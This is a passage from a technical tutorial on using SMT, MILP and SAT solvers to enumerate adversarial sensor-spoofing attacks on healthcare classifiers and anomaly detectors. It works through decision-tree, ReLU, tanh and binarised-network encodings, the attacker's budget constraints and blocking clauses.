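To list every minimal set, the analyst has to find all the groups of gains that exceed 1.5 but would fall short if any member were missing. This is a subset-sum problem, which can be very hard when the sum has to hit a target exactly. Here the sum only has to pass the target, and *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows that an algorithm can therefore find each new set in polynomial time. The paper proves this for protection sets, but the inequality for attack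 sets has the same form.

Their method goes through the features from the largest gain to the smallest and tries both including and omitting each one. It records a set as soon as the total passes the target, and it abandons a branch if adding all the remaining gains would not reach the target. With 7% changes, the search includes oxygen, then heart rate, and records $\{H,O\}$. It goes back, omits heart rate, includes blood pressure and records $\{P,O\}$. It then omits oxygen, but the other two gains add up to only 0.959, so it stops. Every recorded set is minimal because the last feature added has the smallest gain in the set. The total fell short before that feature was added, so removing any other feature would also leave it short.

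The remaining obstacle is the number of minimal attack sets. If 20 features have equal gains and an attack needs ten of them, there are 184,756. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their program on naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply probabilities and so become linear when their logarithms are taken. They asked for up to a million protection sets for each of 94,174 predictions. The program found about 29,000 on average and never took more than 12 seconds for one prediction.

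For untargeted attacks with more than two labels, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each wrong label, using the difference between its score and the true label's score, and then discard any set that contains another set. In a targeted attack, the target label must outscore all the others on the same input, and a change that helps against one may hurt against another, so sorting is not enough. The conditions are still linear inequalities that a solver can handle.

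### A network, layer by layer

A feed-forward neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds a bias to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get $x$, then applies an activation function to $x$ to get its output $y$. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $y = \max(0,x)$. A neuron is active if $x$ is positive and inactive if $x$ is negative. The last layer produces one score per label, so the constraints can omit a final softmax here too.

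Papusha and colleagues give every neuron two solver variables, one for $x$ and one for $y$. The weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and the ReLU becomes a pair of implications:

$$(x<0 \rightarrow y=0)\;\wedge\;(x\ge 0 \rightarrow y=x).$$

The network's formula is the conjunction of these constraints over all neurons. Many other common operations need no implications. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that convolution, average pooling and, after training, batch normalisation are linear.

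Suppose a third version of the monitor is a network with two hidden neurons:

$$x_1 = H-94, \qquad x_2 = 180-H-O, \qquad s = y_1+y_2-9.$$

The network outputs "alarm" if $s$ is above 0. The first neuron responds to a fast heart, and the second to a slow heart combined with low oxygen. For the usual patient, $x_1=-4$ and $x_2=-6$, so both neurons are inactive, $s=-9$ and the output is "stable".

### The ReLU with one binary variable

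MILP solvers do not take implications directly, so the analyst has to express the ReLU through inequalities. Suppose that $x$ always lies between a lower bound $l<0$ and an upper bound $u>0$, and let $d$ be a binary variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Tjeng and colleagues use

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,d,\qquad y\le x-l\,(1-d).$$

The first two inequalities make $y$ at least as large as the correct value, $\max(0,x)$. The other two stop it from being any larger:

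- If $d=0$, the third inequality becomes $y\le 0$, so $y=0$, and $y\ge x$ then requires $x\le 0$. The fourth becomes $y\le x-l$, which has no effect because $x$ is never below $l$.
- If $d=1$, the fourth inequality becomes $y\le x$, so $y=x$, and $y\ge 0$ then requires $x\ge 0$. The third becomes $y\le u$, which has no effect because $x$ is never above $u$.

The encoding is therefore exact. If $x=0$, both values of $d$ are allowed, and both give $y=0$.

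With 10% changes, $H$ can be between 81 and 99 and $O$ between 86.4 and 100. So $x_1$ lies between −13 and 5, and $x_2$ between −19 and 12.6. The constraints for the monitor are

$$y_1\ge 0,\quad y_1\ge H-94,\quad y_1\le 5d_1,\quad y_1\le H-94+13(1-d_1),$$

$$y_2\ge 0,\quad y_2\ge 180-H-O,\quad y_2\le 12.6\,d_2,\quad y_2\le 180-H-O+19(1-d_2),$$

together with the ranges of $H$ and $O$ and the attacker's goal, $y_1+y_2>9$. The two binary variables give four cases:

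| $d_1$ | $d_2$ | What follows | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $y_1+y_2=0$ | no |
| 1 | 0 | $y_1+y_2\le 5$ | no |
| 0 | 1 | $y_1+y_2=180-H-O$, which exceeds 9 if $H+O<171$ | yes |
| 1 | 1 | $H\ge 94$ and $H+O\le 180$, so $O\le 86$, which is out of reach | no |

A solver might return $H=82$ and $O=88$, which makes $y_2=10$ and $s=1$. The only minimal attack set is $\{H,O\}$. If oxygen keeps its true value, heart rate would have to fall below 75 or rise above 103, and if heart rate keeps its true value, oxygen would have to fall below 81. None of these is possible with 10% changes.

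The attack points form a triangle in the plane of $H$ and $O$, with corners at (81, 86.4), (84.6, 86.4) and (81, 90), whatever the blood pressure. ReLU networks typically have flat-sided attack regions like this one, because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. Each combination of active and inactive neurons contributes at most one region for each wrong label, and $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations. Because the sides can slope, a finite list of boxes may not cover a region exactly, although it does for a tree.

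The encoding is now standard. In a 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues used it on small networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. For each of 3,755 predictions, they searched for a minimal set of features that can change the label when allowed to take any value. They also computed which other features must keep their values to guarantee the new label. The two steps together took 0.31 seconds on average.

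### Tight bounds save most of the work

A MILP solver usually avoids trying all $2^n$ cases by first letting each $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear problem that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed problem has no solution, there is no attack. Otherwise, the solver may have to fix one $d$ at 0 and then at 1, solve both versions, and repeat this with other $d$s.

How much the relaxed problem can prove depends on $l$ and $u$. When $d$ can be a fraction, the inequalities limit the neuron's output to

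$$y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l},$$

which is the straight line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. Wider bounds raise this line and let the relaxed neuron produce outputs far above the true ones.

With 7% changes, $x_1$ lies between −10.3 and 2.3 and $x_2$ between −16.3 and 7.02. The two upper bounds add up to 9.32, which is above 9, so they do not rule out an attack. But the first neuron reaches its upper bound only at the highest permitted heart rate, and the second only at the lowest. The relaxed problem accounts for this conflict because it contains both equations for $H$. Its maximum for $y_1+y_2$ is 7.02, which is below 9, so the solver can prove that no attack exists without having to fix either $d$. With bounds of −100 and 100 for both neurons, the relaxed maximum would have been about 98, and the solver would have had to go through the cases.

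Bounds help even more when they settle the neuron's state in advance. If $u\le 0$, the output is always 0, and if $l\ge 0$, it always equals $x$. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable, and a stable neuron needs no binary variable. If heart rate can change by at most 4%, it can reach only 93.6, so the monitor's first neuron is always inactive and can be removed.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get bounds. It combines the lowest and highest values of each input according to the sign of its weight. This is exact for the first layer if the budget sets a separate range for each feature. In later layers, it ignores that neurons share inputs, as with the total of 9.32, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Solving a linear program for each neuron gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs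 only for neurons whose state is still undetermined.

They measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs. Finding an attack on an image or proving that there was none took 3.5 seconds on average. When they replaced each neuron's two bounds with a symmetric pair, $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$, the average rose to about 77 minutes. When they calculated the bounds for all valid images instead of only those within the attacker's budget, the average was 58 seconds.

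How hard a network is to check depends more on its number of unstable neurons than on its size. On average, only 121 of this classifier's ReLUs were possibly unstable. A second classifier with the same architecture but a different training method had 546, and checking it took 136 seconds per image. A larger budget also widens the bounds and makes more neurons unstable, so a network that is easy to check for small changes can be hard to check for large ones.

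Better inequalities can also help. The four above are the tightest possible if nothing is known about $x$ except its bounds, but $x$ is a weighted sum of other variables. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues use this in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) to derive the tightest linear description of a single neuron. It contains exponentially many inequalities, so their method adds only those that the current relaxed solution violates. This made a leading MILP solver seven times faster on smaller problems.

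### Case splitting in SMT solvers

An SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. If it makes all these choices in advance, a network with $n$ ReLUs produces up to $2^n$ separate problems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by putting off each choice for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints, which starts from arbitrary values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's input $x$ and output $y$ temporarily violate $y = \max(0, x)$, and repairs them in the same way. In the paper's experiments, it split a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs had failed.

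If each reading can change by up to 10%, a search on the two-neuron monitor could start from the patient's true readings, where both outputs are 0, and raise $y_2$ to 10 to meet the attacker's goal. This value doesn't match $x_2$, which is still −6, so the method sets $x_2$ to 10 as well. This requires $H+O=170$. With oxygen at 96, heart rate would have to be 74, which is out of range, so the method sets heart rate to 81 and oxygen to 89. The first neuron remains inactive and all the constraints hold, so the search has found an attack without splitting.

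Reluplex also derives new bounds during its search. With 7% changes, $y_1$ is at most 2.3 and $y_2$ at most 7.02. To exceed 9 in total, $y_1$ must be above 1.98 and $y_2$ above 6.7, so both neurons must be active. The bound on $y_1$ then requires $H$ to be above 95.98, and the bound on $y_2$ requires $H+O$ to be below 173.3. Together they require oxygen below 77.32, but the attacker can lower it only to 89.28. This contradiction again proves without a split that there is no attack.

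Larger networks usually need splits. In the active case, the solver adds $x\ge 0$ and $y=x$, and in the inactive case, $x\le 0$ and $y=0$. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons and can also fix them as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often fixed the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

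They tested Reluplex on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. The test used eight simple problems, all of which had a solution, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two general SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, the MILP solver Gurobi solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight. Later that year, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their MILP method, which used tighter bounds, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. Speed thus seems to depend less on whether a method uses SMT or MILP than on how early it can determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive.

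Marabou is the main successor to Reluplex. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Marabou divides a query among processors by splitting either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists Marabou as supporting several nonlinear operations as well as piecewise-linear ones.

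Marabou can also produce a proof when its answer is "unsatisfiable" (*Marabou 2.0*, 2024). The proof is a tree that branches at each case split, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. Multiplying the linear constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction such as $0\ge 1$. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a separate program for checking these proofs. Such checks are especially useful when enumerating attacks, because the completeness of the list depends on the solver's final "unsatisfiable" answer.

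### Smooth activation functions

The shortcut for softmax does not work for hidden neurons that use the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(x) = (e^x-e^{-x})/(e^x+e^{-x})$. The next layer adds up the neurons' outputs, so their exact values matter, not only their order. Both functions are curved everywhere, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces them exactly.

One option is to approximate the curve with straight pieces, an approach that *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) traces to work by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. With this approximation or a Taylor series, the solver analyses a slightly different network, so it can report attacks that fail on the real one and miss attacks that work.

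A safer option is to enclose the curve between two straight lines. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) describes how a verifier carries such lines from layer to layer until it has a linear lower and upper bound on the final score. Suppose a neuron computes $\tanh(x)$ and $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The curve bends downwards there, so it lies above the line joining its end points and below its tangent at 0.5:

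$$0.761\,x \;\le\; \tanh(x) \;\le\; 0.069+0.787\,x.$$

The solver may choose any $y$ between the two lines. Every real attack satisfies these looser constraints, so a result of "unsatisfiable" still proves that no attack exists. A solution may be spurious, because the true $\tanh(x)$ is only one of the permitted values. The analyst can check a solution by running the real network on that input.

If the solution is spurious or the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can split the range of $x$ and draw new lines for each part. The lines above are up to 0.095 apart. Splitting at 0.5 and redrawing them the same way reduces the maximum gap to about 0.024. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends this splitting from sigmoid and tanh to nonlinear functions in general.

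The choice of lines also affects how many splits are needed. Both functions bend upwards for negative $x$ and downwards for positive $x$, so if the range includes 0, the line between the end points may cross the curve and so fail as a bound. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) looks for the tightest lines, but notes that even tight relaxations are sometimes too weak to give an answer without splitting.

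A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, so the process always ends. With tanh, a small approximation error remains after any number of splits. The verifier can rule out attacks wherever the true label's score leads by more than this error, but inputs very close to the decision boundary can stay undecided. A list of attack regions for a tanh network is therefore complete only up to a chosen tolerance.

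### Binarised networks as pure logic

In a binarised network, all weights and neuron outputs are either 1 or −1, which saves memory and computing time on small devices. Narodytska and colleagues show that such a network translates exactly into a SAT formula containing no real numbers.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, each 1 or −1, and outputs 1 if $v_1+v_2-v_3-0.5\ge 0$ and −1 otherwise. The sum $v_1+v_2-v_3$ is always a whole number, so the condition is the same as $v_1+v_2-v_3\ge 1$. Let $k$ be the number of true statements among "$v_1=1$", "$v_2=1$" and "$v_3=-1$". Each true statement adds 1 to the sum and each false one subtracts 1, so the sum is $2k-3$, and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when $k\ge 2$. In the same way, every neuron tests whether at least $D$ of its $m$ statements are true. Batch normalisation usually only changes $D$ or reverses the comparison.

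To express the count in logic, Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter. Let $q_i$ be the $i$-th statement, and let $r_{i,j}$ mean "at least $j$ of the first $i$ statements are true". Then

$$r_{i,j} \iff r_{i-1,j}\;\vee\;(q_i\wedge r_{i-1,j-1}).$$

Either at least $j$ of the earlier statements are true, or at least $j-1$ of them are true and $q_i$ is also true. The last of these variables, $r_{m,D}$, is the neuron's output. This takes about $m\times D$ extra variables per neuron, whereas listing every combination of $D$ statements could take exponentially many clauses. The final comparison between two labels also becomes a count, because inputs with the same weight for both labels cancel out.

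The network's input must be a list of whole numbers, each written in binary. Pixels already have this form, but real-valued sensor readings would need rounding first. Narodytska and colleagues found an attack or proved that none existed for up to 95% of the images of handwritten digits they tried.

They also sped up the search by dividing the network in two. The solver first finds an output that the attacker can make the first block of layers produce, then checks whether the remaining layers can turn it into a wrong label. If they can't, the solver identifies the reason and excludes every first-block output that fails for the same reason. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) instead modifies the SAT solver to handle counts directly, without translating them into clauses.

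A solver listing attacks can return the same altered input several times with different values for the extra variables. This can happen when the encoding states only that $r_{i,j}$ implies the count, and not the reverse, because $r_{i,j}$ may then be false even when the count is high enough. The "if and only if" in the sequential counter prevents this by making the input determine every other variable. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), which counts the inputs that violate a property, proves that its encoding preserves the number of solutions in this sense. If an encoding does not, the analyst has to write each blocking clause using only the input variables.

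## The attacker's budget, goal and need to avoid detection as constraints

The solver needs both the encoded classifier and constraints that describe the attacker. These constraints specify what the attacker can alter and by how much, which wrong label they want, and which altered inputs would reveal the attack.

### Which readings change, and how many

Haque and colleagues model the attacker in SHChecker with four constraints. Let $v_i$ be the true value of reading $i$, $\Delta_i$ the amount the attacker adds and $x_i$ the value the classifier receives. The access variable $a_i$ is 1 if the attacker uses access to that reading and 0 if not. $M$ caps the number of altered readings, and $A$ caps each change as a fraction of the true value:

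$$x_i=v_i+\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i\neq 0\rightarrow a_i=1,\qquad \sum_i a_i\le M,\qquad |\Delta_i|\le A\,|v_i|.$$

If the attacker cannot change a reading, the analyst sets its access variable $a_i$ to 0, which forces $\Delta_i=0$. The solver chooses the values of the other access variables. With 10% changes, the decision-tree monitor had two minimal attack sets, $\{H\}$ and $\{P,O\}$. Setting $M=1$ removes $\{P,O\}$, setting $a_H=0$ removes $\{H\}$, and no attack remains when both are set.

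Both SHChecker papers print the implication backwards, from access to change, which would force the attacker to alter every reading within reach. The pseudocode in the 2024 paper has the correct direction but counts an unaltered reading as −1 instead of 0. With eight readings and $M=2$, an attacker could then alter five, because five ones and three minus ones add up to 2.

To list attacks, it helps to make the implication hold in both directions, so that $a_i=1$ exactly when $\Delta_i\neq 0$. As with the sequential counter, this prevents duplicate solutions. The variables equal to 1 then identify an attack set.

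For a MILP solver, one pair of inequalities covers both access and size:

$$-A\,|v_i|\,a_i\;\le\;\Delta_i\;\le\;A\,|v_i|\,a_i.$$

The analyst can minimise $\sum_i a_i$ instead of capping it. *Training Strategies for Autoencoder-based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) does this for a power grid with 118 buses, using a MILP to find the fewest measurements an attacker must corrupt to falsify a chosen measurement without detection.

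A cap on readings differs from a cap on devices when one device reports several readings. In the system that Haque and colleagues describe, one blood-pressure sensor reports both systolic and diastolic pressure, but their formal model assumes a separate sensor for each reading. If $M$ is meant to limit devices, all the readings from one device should share an access variable.

### How to measure the size of a change

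SHChecker uses a relative limit because a drastic change from recent values could lead the controller to detect the attack. The formula compares the false reading with the true one, but the controller can compare it only with earlier reported readings. The two comparisons give similar results if the patient's condition changes slowly and the earlier readings were genuine.

Relative limits also depend on where the unit places zero. A 10% limit lets a body temperature of 37 °C change by 3.7 °C, but the same temperature recorded as 98.6 °F can change by 9.86 °F, or about 5.5 °C. A true reading of zero, which is common for blood alcohol, cannot change at all. An absolute limit, such as 5 beats per minute, avoids both problems, but the analyst has to choose one for every sensor.

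Another option is to limit a norm, which combines all the changes into one number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the changes without their signs, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The number of changed features is often written $\ell_0$. For the patient with $H=90$, $P=130$ and $O=96$, the two attacks on the decision tree need changes of these sizes:

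| Measure | Attack through $H$ | Attack through $P$ and $O$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest percentage change | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Sum of percentage changes | 5.6% | 11.9% |
| $\ell_2$ norm of percentage changes | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Largest change in the reading's own units | 5 | 10 |
| Number of altered readings | 1 | 2 |

A limit of 8% on each reading allows both attacks, but a limit of 8% on the sum or the $\ell_2$ norm of the changes allows only the one through heart rate. If the limits are instead 4 beats per minute for heart rate, 12 mmHg for blood pressure and 5 percentage points for oxygen, only the attack through blood pressure and oxygen works. The choice of limit can therefore affect which sensor a hospital secures first.

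The $\ell_1$ norm stays linear if each reading gets one extra variable, whereas the $\ell_2$ norm needs a solver that accepts squares. Norms also handle categories poorly when the table stores them as yes/no columns. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching categories, for example from [0,1,0] to [1,0,0], always produces the same large $\ell_2$ distance. This distance is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so a limit of 1 rules out every change of category, however minor.

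No formula can give the right value of $A$ because it depends on the domain, so Haque and colleagues leave a systematic way of choosing it to future work. The chosen value needs a justification, such as the sensor's normal error or the largest jump between consecutive readings in past data.

### The label the attacker wants

With a score $s_j$ for each label $j$, a targeted attack towards label $t$ and an untargeted attack on true label $c$ require, respectively,

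$$\bigwedge_{j\neq t} s_t>s_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigvee_{j\neq c} s_j>s_c .$$

An anomaly detector complicates the untargeted goal. SHChecker's detector judges the readings against the classifier's label, so the solver needs to know which wrong label wins. Let $D_t(x)$ mean that input $x$ looks normal for label $t$. The untargeted goal becomes

$$\bigvee_{t\neq c}\bigl(\kappa(x)=t\;\wedge\;D_t(x)\bigr).$$

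The analyst can give the solver this whole formula or run one targeted query for each wrong label. Florida International University's patent on SHChecker, *Systems and methods for formal threat analysis of a smart healthcare system*, describes the second approach. After reporting an attack, the system changes the goal and runs again until it has covered every goal the user chose. Haque and colleagues' 2021 paper collects the results in an "attack matrix", which records the wrong labels an attacker can reach from a given status. Separate answers are useful because some wrong labels lead to more dangerous treatment than others. An analyst who cares only about the more dangerous labels can restrict the formula to them.

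Both goals assume that the original label is still correct for the altered input. This holds for false sensor readings, since they don't change the patient's condition. It can fail for other data. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the bank may now be right to refuse the loan.

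### Rules that real data obey

Attacks on images need few extra rules. Each pixel is a number in a fixed range, and if every pixel changes only slightly, the result is still a valid image that looks like the original. Rows of a table have no such guarantee, because their columns have different types and depend on each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data and found three kinds of rule:

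| Rule | Example | Constraint | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some features are fixed | Date of birth | $a_i=0$ | 33 |
| Each feature has a valid range and format | Exactly one of three categories applies | $z_1+z_2+z_3=1$, each $z$ is 0 or 1 | 38 |
| Features depend on each other | Total debt is mortgage debt plus card debt | $d=m+c$ | 28 |

Only 13 studies used all three constraints. Most such constraints are linear or easy to make linear. For example, if income is positive, "debt divided by income is at most 0.4" becomes "debt is at most 0.4 times income". A constraint that compares a ratio of two features with a third feature leads to a product of variables, which a linear solver cannot handle directly.

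Ignoring the rules for valid inputs can make a classifier look safer than it is. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a classifier of network traffic with two numerical and two categorical features. A method designed for unrestricted inputs changed the label of 81.8% of the records, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. After discounting for invalid and implausible records, its success rate was 0.12%. A version that corrected the formats afterwards reached 42.9%, and a method built for tabular data reached 89.2%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the classifier's worst-case robustness score was 73 against the unrestricted methods and 13 against those that followed the rules.

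Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, found a similar gap. They wrote the rules as $g(x)\le b$ and looked for the change $\delta$ with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm for which $g(x+\delta)\le b$ and the classifier's label is wrong. They compared their method with a standard attack that ignores the rules, giving both the same limit on $\delta$ and counting only attacks that obeyed the rules. Across five datasets, the standard attack succeeded on 0% to 33% of inputs, and theirs on 26% to 98%.

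These fast methods must steer or correct their results to satisfy the rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes one that repairs the altered input after every step and another that adds a penalty for each broken rule. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses a method that checks the altered input with a SAT solver and adjusts it if it breaks a rule. When the solver does the whole search, the rules are included as constraints, so every solution obeys them.

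The solver must still be given the rules, and Nishad and colleagues learn some of them from normal data. They look for weights $w$ that make the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ close to zero on every normal input. For a water-distribution plant with 123 sensors and actuators, this sum averaged 0.0097 on normal test readings and 0.2327 on anomalous ones. Such a rule is linear, so a solver could use it directly. For loan applications, however, the average was 0.0033 for both classes, so the rule would not have separated them.

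An overly strict rule is a more serious mistake than a missing one. A missing rule adds impossible attacks to the list, which wastes the defender's effort, but an overly strict rule removes real attacks and can lead the solver to report "unsatisfiable" for a vulnerable system. Rules learned from data can be too strict if the data omit rare but genuine cases.

An attacker's false readings can break a law of physiology, such as the rule that diastolic pressure cannot exceed systolic pressure. The attack then fails only if a program or a nurse rejects the readings, so the analyst should include a rule only if something in the system enforces it. It also helps to test each rule on the true data. The example patient in both SHChecker papers breaks the blood pressure rule, with a true systolic pressure of 75.98 and a diastolic pressure of 153.56, so either the two columns are swapped or the synthetic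 data are unrealistic.

### A clustering detector as a set of polygons

A classifier labels even readings unlike any in its training data, and SHChecker's anomaly detector is meant to catch these. To build it, Haque and colleagues group the normal data by label and take two sensors at a time, so that each record becomes a point in a plane. They then cluster the points with either DBSCAN or k-means. DBSCAN joins points that have enough close neighbours and treats isolated points as noise, while k-means assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

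Neither algorithm produces an explicit boundary that a solver could use, so Haque and colleagues draw a concave hull around each cluster. This is a polygon that follows the outline of the points closely, including any dents. A convex hull would stretch across the dents and accept readings from areas with no normal data.

To test whether a point $(p,q)$ lies inside a polygon, they draw a horizontal ray from it to the right and count the edges that the ray crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. For an edge from $(p_1,q_1)$ up to $(p_2,q_2)$, the ray crosses it exactly when

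$$q_1<q\le q_2\;\;\wedge\;\;(p-p_1)(q_2-q_1)<(q-q_1)(p_2-p_1).$$

The first condition requires the point to be level with the edge, and the second requires it to be to the left of the edge. The corners' coordinates are fixed, so both conditions are linear in $p$ and $q$. Using $<$ at one end and $\le$ at the other avoids counting a corner twice where one edge ends and the next continues upwards. The SHChecker papers print the second condition with the end points swapped in two of its terms. For a vertical edge, that version holds for every positive $p$, even if the point is to the right of the edge.

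Suppose the normal "alarm" data for heart rate and blood pressure form one cluster, whose hull has corners at (95, 135), (125, 135), (125, 175), (110, 150) and (95, 160). The bottom edge is horizontal and never counts. The other four give these results for three pairs of readings $(H,P)$:

| Edge | Crossed if | (97, 130) | (97, 140) | (105, 157) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | $135<P\le175$ and $H<125$ | no | yes | yes |
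| Upper right | $150<P\le175$ and $H<110+0.6(P-150)$ | no | no | yes |
| Upper left | $150<P\le160$ and $H<110-1.5(P-150)$ | no | no | no |
| Left | $135<P\le160$ and $H<95$ | no | no | no |
| Crossings | | 0, outside | 1, inside | 2, outside |

For the usual patient, a false heart rate of 97 was enough to make the decision tree output "alarm". The detector rejects this attack because a heart rate of 97 and the true blood pressure of 130 together lie outside the cluster. If the attacker also raises the blood pressure reading to 140, the pair passes. A convex hull would have included the point (105, 157), which lies in the dent at the top of the polygon.

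The solver's formula gives each edge a true/false variable for whether the ray crosses it, and an exclusive-or over these variables tests whether the number of crossings is odd. Each variable must be true if and only if the ray crosses its edge. The 2021 paper prints this two-way condition, but the 2024 paper prints a one-way implication, which lets a variable be false even when the ray crosses the edge. The solver could then set the variable for one of the two crossings for (105, 157) to false and wrongly place the point inside.

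### Why the detector works on pairs

The detector accepts an input for label $j$ if every pair of readings lies inside at least one of that label's clusters for the pair:

$$D_j(x)\iff\bigwedge_{\{a,b\}}\;\bigvee_k\;\text{inside}(x_a,x_b;\,C_{a,b,j,k}),$$

where $C_{a,b,j,k}$ is the $k$-th cluster for sensors $a$ and $b$ and label $j$. Eight sensors form 28 pairs, and 30 sensors form 435.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that considered all the readings together would be more accurate. But a hull in many dimensions needs more points than many of their clusters contain, and its boundary would make the constraints too complicated to solve. Even when the detector considers readings only in pairs, it accounts for most of the solver's work.

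They compared the two detectors by counting the records each flagged as outliers. On their synthetic dataset, the detector that used all readings together flagged 3,178 of 17,000 records, and the one that used pairs flagged 3,033, about 95% as many. On a hospital dataset of 209,115 records, the counts were 26,799 and 25,900, or about 97% as many. On a small diabetes dataset, they were 37 and 32, or only about 86% as many. The pairs detector can miss an abnormal combination of three readings if each pair within it is normal.

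### The complete condition

An attack that moves a patient from label $c$ to label $t$ has to satisfy the budget, any domain rules and

$$\kappa(v)=c\;\wedge\;D_c(v)\;\wedge\;\kappa(x)=t\;\wedge\;D_t(x).$$

The true readings must fit the true label in both the classifier and the detector, and the altered readings must fit the new label in both. An attacker who wants a false alarm therefore has to make the readings resemble those of patients who really needed an alarm, which often means altering more readings than fooling the classifier alone would require.

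The two conditions on $v$ contain no unknowns, so the analyst can check them before starting the solver. If either fails, the formula is unsatisfiable for every attacker, however large the budget. This means only that the classifier or the detector was already wrong about the genuine readings, so an analyst who counted the patient as safe from attack would overstate the system's resilience. The pairs detector flagged about 18% of the synthetic records and 12% of the hospital records.

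## Algorithms that go from one attack to all of them

Once the classifier, the anomaly detector and the attacker are written as constraints, a solver can return an attack. To get the others, the analyst adds a blocking clause after each attack and runs the solver again, until it returns "unsatisfiable".

SHChecker's published algorithm lacks this loop and stops at the first attack it finds. To list attacks, a programmer would have to add the loop and run it to the end for one goal and one level of attacker resources before moving on to a stronger attacker or another goal. Each goal needs its own clauses, because a false heart rate may be enough to cause one wrong label but not another. The programmer also has to decide which attacks count as the same. Even for the small tree monitor, this decision can change the list from two attacks to infinitely many.

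### What a blocking clause excludes

The tree monitor outputs "alarm" if $H>95$, or if $P>140$ and $O\le 92$. For the usual patient ($H=90$, $P=130$, $O=96$), a 10% budget allows 19 whole-number values of $H$, 27 of $P$ and 14 of $O$, or 7,182 permitted inputs. Of these, $4\times 27\times 14=1{,}512$ have a heart rate above 95, and another $15\times 3\times 6=270$ reach the other alarm leaf, for a total of 1,782 attack points.

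Suppose the solver first returns $H=96$ with the other readings unchanged. The clause $H\neq 96\vee P\neq 130\vee O\neq 96$ excludes only this input. The next answer may well be the same attack with a blood pressure of 131, and with such clauses the loop needs 1,783 calls, including the last one, which returns "unsatisfiable". The clause $H\le 95$ excludes the whole leaf that the input reached. Let the access variable $a_H$ be 1 if the attacker alters the heart rate. The clause $a_H=0$ then excludes every attack that changes the heart rate to any false value, alone or along with other readings.

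| What the list contains | What each clause excludes | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Attack points | One input | 1,782 |
| Attack regions | One leaf of the tree | 2 |
| Attack sets | One exact combination of altered readings | 5 |
| Minimal attack sets | A set and every larger set that contains it | 2 |

Of the four rows, only the number of points depends on how finely the sensors measure. If they reported one decimal place, there would be 1,671,390 attack points. With real numbers there are infinitely many, and a loop that excludes one point at a time never ends, because after 96 the solver can return 96.1, then 96.01, and so on.

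The clause excludes an attack set $S$ and every set that contains it by requiring at least one reading in $S$ to keep its true value. The constraint is $\bigvee_{i\in S}(a_i=0)$ for an SMT solver and $\sum_{i\in S}a_i\le |S|-1$ for a MILP solver. If the solver's attack alters both $H$ and $P$ when altering $H$ alone would work, the clause excludes only sets that contain both, so $\{H\}$ can still appear in a later round. The list will still be complete, but the analyst has to delete $\{H,P\}$ afterwards.

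The loop produces no such extras if the solver minimises the number of altered readings in every round. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues list sets in order of size this way in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020). An analyst who has to stop early, after the solver has returned a set of three readings, still has every minimal attack set of one or two.

### Projection and partial assignments

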